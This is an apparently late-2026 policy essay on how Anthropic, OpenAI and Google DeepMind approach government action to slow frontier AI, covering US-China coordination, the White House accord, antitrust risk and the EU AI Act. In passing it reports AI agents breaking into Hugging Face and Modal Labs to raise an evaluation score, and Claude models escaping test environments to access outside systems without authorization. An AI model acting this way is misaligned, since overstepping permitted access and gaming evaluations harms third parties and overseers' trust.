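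In September, Hassabis, Google's James Manyika and the lab's co-founder Shane Legg became directors of the new DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI. The institute warns that its essays "should not be read as Google's official view" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Hassabis supported Amodei's call that month for a slowdown, and Legg called it "worth considering", but neither statement obliges Google to do anything.

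The lab's own documents contain much less about international bodies. Its long April 2025 paper on AGI safety sorts the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on technical defences against the first two. Structural risks arise when many AI systems interact and no single one is at fault, so they are the hardest for a lab to fix alone and the most likely to need government action. According to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025), the paper discusses policy changes as a starting point for conversation. Legg told Axios that AGI "can and should be regulated".

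In practice, the lab has cooperated with one government body at a time. In December 2025 it expanded its research partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes the partnership as covering basic safety and security research. This work is useful, and a bit like a very small version of the AI Safety Project, but the agreement gives Britain no power over what Google trains or releases.

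Google's formal submissions differ more sharply from what Hassabis says. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Google told the US Commerce Department that it opposed a "Department of AI" and preferred to have existing regulators handle AI in their own fields, with technical guidance from NIST. In March 2025, in response to the same White House request for ideas that OpenAI answered, Google asked for national rules to replace differing state laws, more energy for data centres, room to train on copyrighted material, and export controls that would burden American cloud companies less. Internationally, it wanted the government to develop standards with friendly countries and to oppose foreign rules that hold back American AI.

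A company can want what Google's submissions request and also want a CERN for AGI. The submissions concern the next few years of business, while Hassabis is talking about the last steps before a much stronger technology. But he expects those steps within two to three years, so the two periods overlap. Common standards among allies would fit either programme. A joint lab, however, would need Google's chips and models, and an inspectorate would need access to its data centres. Google offered neither in those submissions.

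## Do the labs want a coalition of democracies or an agreement that includes China?

Anthropic wants both, but the coalition comes first. Amodei has described an alliance of democracies since 2024, but he made coordination with China a step in his plans only in September 2026. OpenAI and Hassabis have said less about which countries to include.

### From an "entente" to a coalition

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" in which a group of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The resulting lead in AI would give them military superiority. They would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for support, until even their worst adversaries were better off accepting the same deal than competing. At best, he thought, this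 could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant.

He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Under that programme, the United States supplied Iran's first reactor. AI should be easier to withdraw than a reactor, at least while it runs in the coalition's own data centres, because the coalition can cut off a country that changes sides.

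In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a lead they could use to build AI more carefully. At Davos that month, he said an enforceable agreement for the United States and China to slow down would be very hard to get. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work something out. His objection to an agreement with China was mainly about enforcement, since he reportedly said in February that he would accept a slowdown that was enforceable on both sides.

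The June 2026 version is the most detailed. Amodei imagines 100 million AI "geniuses", with ten million working on military strategy, ten million on making drones, and so on. A country three years behind might fare like medieval swordsmen against Second World War Marines. To avoid falling that far behind, democracies would start by sharing chips and chipmaking machines freely among themselves and denying them to adversaries. He wants the United States to tighten its export controls and its allies to adopt similar ones.

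Members would then adopt compatible safety rules, so that a company could comply with all of them and regulators could learn from each other. They would defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences, and share the economic gains, for example by harmonising how they approve AI-designed drugs. These benefits should attract new members and put countries that stay out at a disadvantage. The coalition would gradually admit less naturally aligned countries that met its standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

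It is hard to see how China could join, because one of the standards requires members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The Chinese Communist Party would have to change how it governs, as well as how China's companies build AI. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't restrict how states treat their own citizens, and nearly every dictatorship in the world has signed it.

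### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two ways the competition between the United States and China could go. In the first, Washington tightens export controls and disrupts "distillation attacks", in which a lab asks a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. By 2028 democracies have a commanding lead, which Anthropic thinks could be 12 to 24 months, and they set the rules for AI. In the second, Washington leaves these loopholes open. Chinese labs catch up with American labs or overtake them, and authoritarian governments shape the rules and have the best tools for automated repression.

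The argument depends heavily on chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. By another estimate, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens export controls. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and build better models, which then help build the next ones.

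But in the same paper Anthropic put American models only "at least several months" ahead, a small lead for such an advantage in chips. It says this is because Chinese labs have excellent researchers, get round the export controls and copy American models. If copying accounts for much of the result, chip controls alone won't produce a two-year lead. Washington would also have to stop the copying, which is awkward because American labs make their money by selling access to the models that people copy.

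Anthropic also worries that if Chinese labs are close behind, American labs will feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments will be afraid to regulate. Chinese labs also looked less careful in 2025. Only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

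The United States could also tighten the controls and see China catch up anyway with its own chips, or it could get its two-year lead and find that China refuses to talk. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

The history of arms control gives mixed support for that. Soviet negotiators walked out after NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe in 1983, but the Soviet Union still signed the missile treaty of 1987. In 1946, though, the United States had the only atomic bombs and proposed international control of nuclear weapons under the Baruch Plan. It would have given up its own bombs only once inspections were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb three years later. Anthropic's first scenario looks more like 1946, since the side that is behind would have to stop catching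 up while the other side kept its lead.

### The case for including China

In his September essay, Amodei made global coordination the third step of his plan for pacing. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". He restated the step in November, this time naming China and adding that Washington should maintain export controls at the same time. He still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

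The best reason to include China is that a coalition can't keep an AI disaster outside its borders. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that a biological weapon designed with a frontier model would threaten people regardless of which countries their government sides with, and so would an AI that escaped human control. It also predicts that a closed group of states would struggle with verification and legitimacy, because the countries it most needs to check would have had no part in writing the rules.

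Amodei can fairly reply that export controls reduce this risk without an agreement. A Chinese lab with fewer chips will probably take longer to build a model that could cause the disaster. This only delays the problem, but an agreement to slow down would also mostly provide a delay.

Karpf thinks all three steps of the September plan benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Export controls on chips, for example, restrict Nvidia and the Chinese labs, and leave Anthropic with weaker competitors. Anthropic has given up some business over its views on China, since in September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms. It would give up far more under a joint slowdown, which would limit its own training.

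OpenAI's position is between Amodei's coalition and a global agreement. It has asked Washington to protect the American lead in computing, and Altman's US-led forum would offer access to the technology as a reward, much like Amodei's coalition. But a country could qualify for the forum by following its rules, even if it isn't a democracy. Hassabis comes closest to supporting a global agreement because he has proposed a joint international lab, though his only detailed plan is for an American body.

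### Can the United States keep its lead and also spend it?

A large lead would make an agreement with China safer for the United States. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries agree to develop AI at half speed, but China secretly continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month each month, so the United States has a year to discover the cheating before China catches up. An 18-month lead would give it three years, and longer if China lacks the chips to go at full speed.

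The side that is ahead can accept weaker inspections. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, lists how certain a verifier needs to be among the political choices in designing a verification scheme. That the answer depends on the size of the lead is a good reason to treat it as a political choice.

But the same lead makes the deal worse for China. If both countries keep their word, China stays L months of progress behind and needs twice as long to cover that distance. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

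Threatening to restrict China's chips gives China a reason to sign an agreement to slow down only if signing would end the threat. Amodei's November wording pairs coordination with unchanged export controls, which seems to rule out the most valuable concession the United States could offer. He might answer that China has its own reasons to sign, because an AI that escaped from a Chinese lab would endanger the Communist Party too. I expect that to be enough for sharing warnings about accidents or keeping AI away from biological weapons, but probably not for limiting the pace of development.

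Democracies could also use their lead to slow down without any agreement. In September 2026 Amodei hoped for an extra year or two to work on alignment, about the same as the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to gain over China. The coalition could slow down by that much and still not fall behind. But Anthropic expects to have this larger lead by 2028, while Amodei feared that same September that a dangerous swarm of AI agents might be only six to twelve months away. Anthropic makes a decent case for using the lead either to slow down or to negotiate, but if democracies use it up by slowing down, they will no longer have it when they negotiate.

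So far Washington seems more interested in keeping its lead than in using it. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Anthropic had argued that governments would be more willing to regulate if they were comfortably ahead. A lead of several months may be too small for that, or possibly no lead would be large enough.

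Chips may also be losing their value as a bargaining tool. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If so, China still needs better American chips, and Washington could get a lot in return for them. But those are the chips Amodei most wants to withhold, and the offer will be worth less each year that Chinese chips improve.

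### Checking compliance inside a rival state

In the United States, Amodei relies on evaluators embedded in the labs to report what the labs are doing. If a lab ignored them, they could go to Congress, and employees could go to the newspapers. An evaluator in a Chinese lab would need permission from the Chinese government, whose compliance would itself be in doubt, and a Chinese employee who leaked to foreigners could go to prison. The United States would need inspectors with a right to enter Chinese labs, or its own intelligence services, to get the same information.

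Export controls complicate this work. An agreement would probably start with each country declaring its AI chips. An honest declaration from China would include any banned Nvidia chips its companies had smuggled in, which would embarrass the government and expose the suppliers. Negotiators could solve this with an amnesty, though American officials might object to rewarding smugglers.

Export controls also push China towards chips that foreigners can't count, because Americans hold Nvidia's sales records but not Huawei's. The uncounted share is fairly small for now, since Huawei's production is 4% of Nvidia's, but it will grow if China's chip industry succeeds.

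Rented computing power raises a similar problem. In mid-November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne. These rented chips are probably the easiest part of China's computing power to monitor, because someone outside China runs the data centre and can turn off the machines. If Chinese companies lose that access, they will have less computing power, but a larger share of it will be in China, where it is probably harder to monitor.

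Inspection would also have to be mutual, because China has as much reason to suspect hidden training runs in Texas as the United States has to suspect them in Guizhou. Chinese inspectors would therefore want access to the data centres that Anthropic uses, at a time when Anthropic has delayed its next model partly to make the weights harder to steal.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments first reacted with suspicion to the September calls for a slowdown. Trump called the existential fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and Chinese-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But within two weeks of Amodei's essay, the two governments had agreed on two modest steps.

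During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported. *Urgent* (2026), from Chinese state news agency Xinhua, closely matches the American announcement, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "artificial intelligence". Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026).

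If runaway agents from an American lab attacked Chinese hospitals, a quick call through the channel might persuade Beijing that the United States hadn't ordered the attack. But officials could make that call only if they knew about the attack, and the lab might take days to notice it or might decide not to tell them. The channel also doesn't limit what anyone may build. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't sign their first treaty limiting long-range missiles until nine years later.

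In November, before travelling to China, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. President Biden's agreement with Xi in November 2024 covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

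It is hard to say how much further, because Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and then, in the same sentence, of "major military actions". The second phrase could leave many smaller strikes to machines. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute might also count as a human being involved. The other side would struggle to check, because a drone strike looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it.

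Bessent also told CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The administration is talking to China about safety while tightening chip controls, which roughly follows Amodei's November advice and does not slow American labs.

The Washington think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. This work could begin without either country first accepting a limit, and it would also be useful if an accident suddenly changed the politics. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) begins its scenario for a joint slowdown with such an accident. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

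## What happened when the labs asked governments to help slow AI down?

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic and then most of the industry's leaders asked governments, mainly the US government, to help slow AI down. They wanted the government to make sure that rivals slowed down too, which no lab can do alone. The Trump administration wanted the labs to look after safety themselves. On 29 September the companies signed a White House accord that mostly follows the administration's view.

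### June: an option to pause

In its June report on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic argued that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). A pause would give alignment research and society's institutions time to catch up. Anthropic wasn't asking anyone to use the option yet. It wrote that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

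At this point Anthropic was addressing other labs at least as much as governments. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, the company wanted frontier developers to create a coordinated, verifiable way to slow down or pause, under oversight that everyone trusted. It also planned to brief lawmakers over the following months.

Chinese officials already had a reason to doubt that Anthropic would be neutral about who had to slow down. CFR noted that month that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. This work doesn't contradict the proposal, since the United States negotiated missile treaties while it was building missiles.

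### The letter of 28 July

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs, and that they did both to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

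A week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta and included senior executives. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories and called the letter the most important of its kind in years. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it almost at once.

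The signatories asked Washington to back international work on the technical and institutional "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The request is limited to AI that does AI research, so it has little to do with ordinary chatbots. Governments could also meet it by building the tools, such as ways to check what a data centre is doing, without ever using them.

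The request doesn't call for a slowdown or specify a rate of progress or a date. It also leaves open who would decide when to use the tools, and whether American labs should ever slow down before Chinese ones. Those omissions probably explain how so many people could sign. Somebody who wants to stop AI next year and somebody who thinks a slowdown will never be necessary can both agree that the tools for slowing AI should work.

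An open letter in March 2023 had asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no lab did. Musk signed that letter and launched a new AI company four months later. The 2026 letter asked for less, but many of the people who signed it were building the systems in question, so officials couldn't easily dismiss them as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

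### Why a lab might want a referee

Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Suppose there are two labs, and each values the possible outcomes like this (the numbers are invented):

- Both slow down: 3 each.
- Both race: 2 each.
- One races while the other slows down: 4 for the racer, 0 for the other.

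Racing gives a lab 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Promises to slow down would not change this because each lab gains by breaking its promise, so only a penalty would change the result.

But the labs' leaders say that a reckless winner might lose control of its own AI. If they believe that, racing alone should be worth less than 4. Say it is worth 2.5. Each lab would now prefer to slow down if it knew the other would, and the difficulty is knowing. Let p be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Slowing down is better when

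3p > 2.5p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 0.8.

So a lab has to be at least 80% sure that its rival will slow down too. With four rivals, any one of which could spoil the slowdown, it would have to be about 95% sure of each, since 0.95⁴ is roughly 0.8.

In the first game, the labs need a government to punish them, while in the second they mainly need someone to inspect every lab and tell the others what it is doing. Embedded evaluators could do this. Hassabis said at Davos that he would support a pause if everyone joined, which fits the second game. But a lab in the first game would have good reason to say the same, so a government would be wise to prepare some penalties even if it believes the labs.

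### September: the call and the answers

On 12 September Amodei went beyond asking for tools and called for a slowdown. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. The four men ran or had founded four of the companies that would have to slow down.

The political response was mostly negative. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI czar, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said safety was the companies' responsibility. Trump cited competition from China. Sacks had been hostile to Anthropic's ideas for some time, and in August he had said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", meaning something like the state offices that issue driving licences, which Americans associate with long queues. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

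Sacks and Johnson's answer would have been reasonable if the labs had asked for help making their products safe. A company knows its own systems better than any official does, and it can stop a training run without asking permission, as OpenAI had just done. But the labs had asked for help with the competition between them. Telling each lab to be responsible doesn't help a lab that is willing to slow down but expects its rivals to carry on.

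Trump's objection is harder to dismiss, because a slowdown among American labs alone would help Chinese labs catch up. Amodei's own plan included coordination with authoritarian governments for that reason. The natural next step was to find out whether China would accept limits too, and Trump had just agreed with Xi Jinping to set up a dialogue on AI. But within days he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). It is difficult to keep objecting to a slowdown on these grounds while refusing to work with China. If Chinese competition is what prevents a slowdown, cooperation is the only way to remove that obstacle, short of winning the race.

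Administration officials publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", but Axios had reported in July that some privately admitted that leaving the industry entirely alone was untenable. Fears about cyberattacks had already pushed officials to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### What the companies signed on 29 September

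Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump hosted the industry's leaders at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

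The White House Accord on Super Intelligence consists of one page of text and one page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump signed it, along with Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips to the other companies. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

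The text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it, including that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Sacks and Johnson had said nearly the same thing. Four men who had supported a joint slowdown, or whose companies' leaders had, were now agreeing, for themselves or their firms, that each company should manage by itself.

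The companies then commit to "four layers of controls and audits".

The first layer is internal controls. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also make sure its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

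These controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they cover more than a test before release would. But the named threats do not include automated AI research, which was the subject of the July letter and one of the four risks in Anthropic's June framework. A company could follow the first layer and still let its AI systems design their successors as fast as they can, as long as it monitors them.

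Next, each company gives an internal team the authority to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems. The people who check the safeguards are then separate from those who run them, though both groups work for the same chief executive.

In the third layer, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things. Anthropic's Jack Clark had already written in July that all the frontier developers now accepted third-party testing, Axios reported. But checking that a company's controls operate "as intended" is different from testing a system, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a lab's rule is to release any model that scores below 60 on a test of biological knowledge. An auditor could confirm that the lab ran the test properly and that the model scored 55, but may have no mandate to question whether 60 is a safe limit.

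Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from the auditors and the teams that run the controls, and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

The accord's structure resembles the system for checking accounts at American public companies, which have internal controls, people who check the controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. Enron had an outside auditor and an audit committee, but its accounts were still fraudulent when it collapsed in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that required executives to certify the accounts, made knowingly certifying false ones punishable by prison, and created a public body to inspect the auditors. The accord includes the company's side of this system but not the public body or the penalties.

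### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", which is not a legal category. Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal* (2026) reports that he also called it "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection". Mascellino writes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that ignored it would break its word, and the other signatories, its customers and the president could hold that against it.

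The promise could gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a company that advertised independent audits it didn't have. Investors can also sue listed companies that mislead them, though neither kind of case would require the audits to be good.

The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they were committed to the steps either way. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into law. Amodei, who took part, said that by working with the president "we can win safely", an odd choice of words given that he had asked for a slowdown that month. He may have thought that a weak accord was better than none, and after the Commerce Department's order in June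 Anthropic had good reasons to stay on speaking terms with the White House.

### Who could stop a release?

Under the accord, only the company itself could stop the release of an unsafe model. If an outside evaluator found that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that the filters meant to prevent this didn't work, it would report this to the board committee, which would tell management to fix the filters before release. If the chief executive refused, the board's last resort would be to replace him.

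OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 for reasons unconnected to any particular release. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can eventually replace directors who oppose him. An independent committee may still do a lot of good, since most chief executives would rather fix a filter than fight their own board, but it is least effective when a release matters most to the chief executive.

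Government testers cannot stop a lab from releasing a model, whatever they find. The government's voluntary framework from August applies to "covered frontier models", which the Center for American Progress describes as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. The June order that took Fable and Mythos away from the public relied on export controls, a use of them that the Center calls unprecedented. The administration told companies to police themselves, and it could stop a release only by using these controls, which were written to keep goods from foreigners.

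### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Antitrust law makes it risky for the labs to arrange a slowdown without the government. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts treat agreements to limit output much as they treat price-fixing. If five labs agreed to hold back their next models until June, they would be limiting output, and customers could argue they were paying for worse products as a result.

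A good motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In the 1970s a society of American engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, holding that a group can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A lab that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument, though about a larger danger. The Justice Department has also challenged agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 it sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

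The law allows many other kinds of safety work. Rivals can generally publish research, warn each other about security flaws and develop common tests, as long as they don't use this work to divide up the market. Each lab can also decide on its own to slow down, even if it hopes the others will follow, but labs that promise each other to slow down risk breaking the law.

Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Both can be right, depending on the work. Altman's position holds for shared tests and incident reports, which cover most of what the labs could usefully do in the next few months. But no careful company lawyer would approve a joint limit on training based on Altman's remark.

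On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now called. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

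On the public record, the claim looks weak. Four executives who say they favour the same thing have not necessarily agreed to do it, and a company that asks for a waiver presumably thinks it doesn't yet have permission. Public statements can still carry legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had told a rival, during a call with investors, the terms on which it would end a price war. "We will slow down if you do" is a similar offer. But the Commission brought that case as an invitation to collude, under a statute private plaintiffs can't use, so the subscribers would need to prove an actual agreement.

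The White House accord, in which the six companies agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, doesn't remove the antitrust risk. The president's signature doesn't exempt the companies, because only Congress can grant immunity or authorise somebody else to grant it. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, which said that federal officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it. The companies can probably discuss how to audit a model at these meetings without much risk. Discussing a 60-day wait before using a new model for research would be much riskier.

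Congress has made exceptions to antitrust law before. The Defense Production Act lets officials approve voluntary agreements between competitors, which gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. The Act might conceivably cover agreements on AI safety, but using it to slow AI development would be a stretch because the law is about increasing production.

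In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists about a new exemption for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. There is a good case for caution, since exemptions tend to outlive their reasons (baseball has had one since 1922), and companies that meet to discuss safety could easily start discussing prices. Guidance gives companies only limited protection, though. The Justice Department can tell them it doesn't intend to sue over a plan, but others still can, and the plaintiffs in September were customers.

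A law that made every lab slow down would avoid most of the problem. If Congress required a 60-day wait, the labs wouldn't have to agree on anything, because each would be obeying the law. The waiver matters mainly while there is no such law.

### The November plan and the next Congress

When Amodei set out the contents of such a law on 30 November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The administration's reaction mattered a little less by then because Democrats had won both houses of Congress by wide margins earlier that month and take control in January 2027.

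Democrats have no agreed bill on frontier AI, partly by choice. According to a policy newsletter posted by Rep. Lieu's office, many senior Democrats said privately before the election that there was no advantage in publishing a text until the next Congress, when they expected to control the House. Waiting was a sensible tactic, but it means the drafting starts late. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, described the party as "in the wilderness" on AI policy.

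Democrats also disagree about whether to keep building data centres. In June a senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee called for a freeze, but Josh Gottheimer, a moderate who worries about the race with China, wants construction to continue. A freeze would slow AI down, at least in the United States, but it is a crude tool because it would limit computing power for a hospital's AI system as much as for a lab's experiments in recursive self-improvement. A lab could also respond by giving more of its existing chips to those experiments.

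Congress will also face pressure from outside. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in October on the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong legislation had become much more likely, but would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes.

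The four layers of the accord are the easiest measures to pass into law. Trump has already signed them, six companies have said they will follow them with or without a law, and the text raises the possibility of codifying them. Adding a regulator that could inspect the auditors and fine companies would make them considerably stronger, but it would not slow AI development. To do that, Congress would have to give somebody power over training, or at least write the antitrust exemption that the labs lack, and Trump has shown no sign of wanting either.

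A new law might also come too late. Amodei estimated that the dangerous swarm of AI agents he feared in September could arrive between March and September 2027. The Congress that first sits in January might pass a major law by the summer if it moved unusually fast, but an agency would then have to hire people before it could enforce anything. Hearings could start much sooner, and a committee doesn't need the president's signature to subpoena a lab's documents or call its evaluators to testify.

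## How have the labs acted when a law or an order could bind them?

All three labs have accepted laws that make them publish safety plans, but none fully backed an American bill that would have let officials act before a disaster. California came closest to passing one in 2024. OpenAI and Google, which lobbies on Google DeepMind's behalf, opposed it, and Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after getting the bill's enforcement narrowed. In 2026 the federal government acted against Anthropic anyway, using laws that Congress had written for other purposes.

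### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft applied its strictest duties to "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and policing. European legislators then considered putting general-purpose models in the same category, since a customer can use one model for any of those purposes.

In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" (eDiscovery Today, *OpenAI Lobbied*, 2023). Google and Microsoft had already argued that the regulatory burden should fall on whoever applies a model to a high-risk task. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed the paper to the public a month after Altman asked the US Senate to require licences for AI.

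The argument is half right. Only the customer can know that it is using OpenAI's model to sort job applications, but the customer can't find or fix a dangerous flaw that training left in the model.

The draft AI Act that EU legislators approved in June 2023 put "foundation models" in a separate category, with a shorter list of duties for their makers, rather than treating general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* reports that OpenAI had encouraged this separate category and counts the outcome as a success for OpenAI, though much larger companies wanted the same thing. OpenAI replied, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*, that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

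On 24 May 2023, two days after OpenAI's post on governing superintelligence, Altman said publicly in London that the company would try to comply with the EU AI Act but would leave Europe if it couldn't. He withdrew the threat within two days.

The final Act is stronger than any US law on frontier AI. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model. The Act doesn't require a licence before release, but from August 2026 the Commission can overrule a lab by restricting or recalling its model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its global revenue.

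The labs can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Google signed but complained that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, especially through departures from copyright law and steps that delay approvals (Kroet, 2025). Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* put Europe's possible gain from rapid AI adoption at €1.4 trillion a year by 2034.

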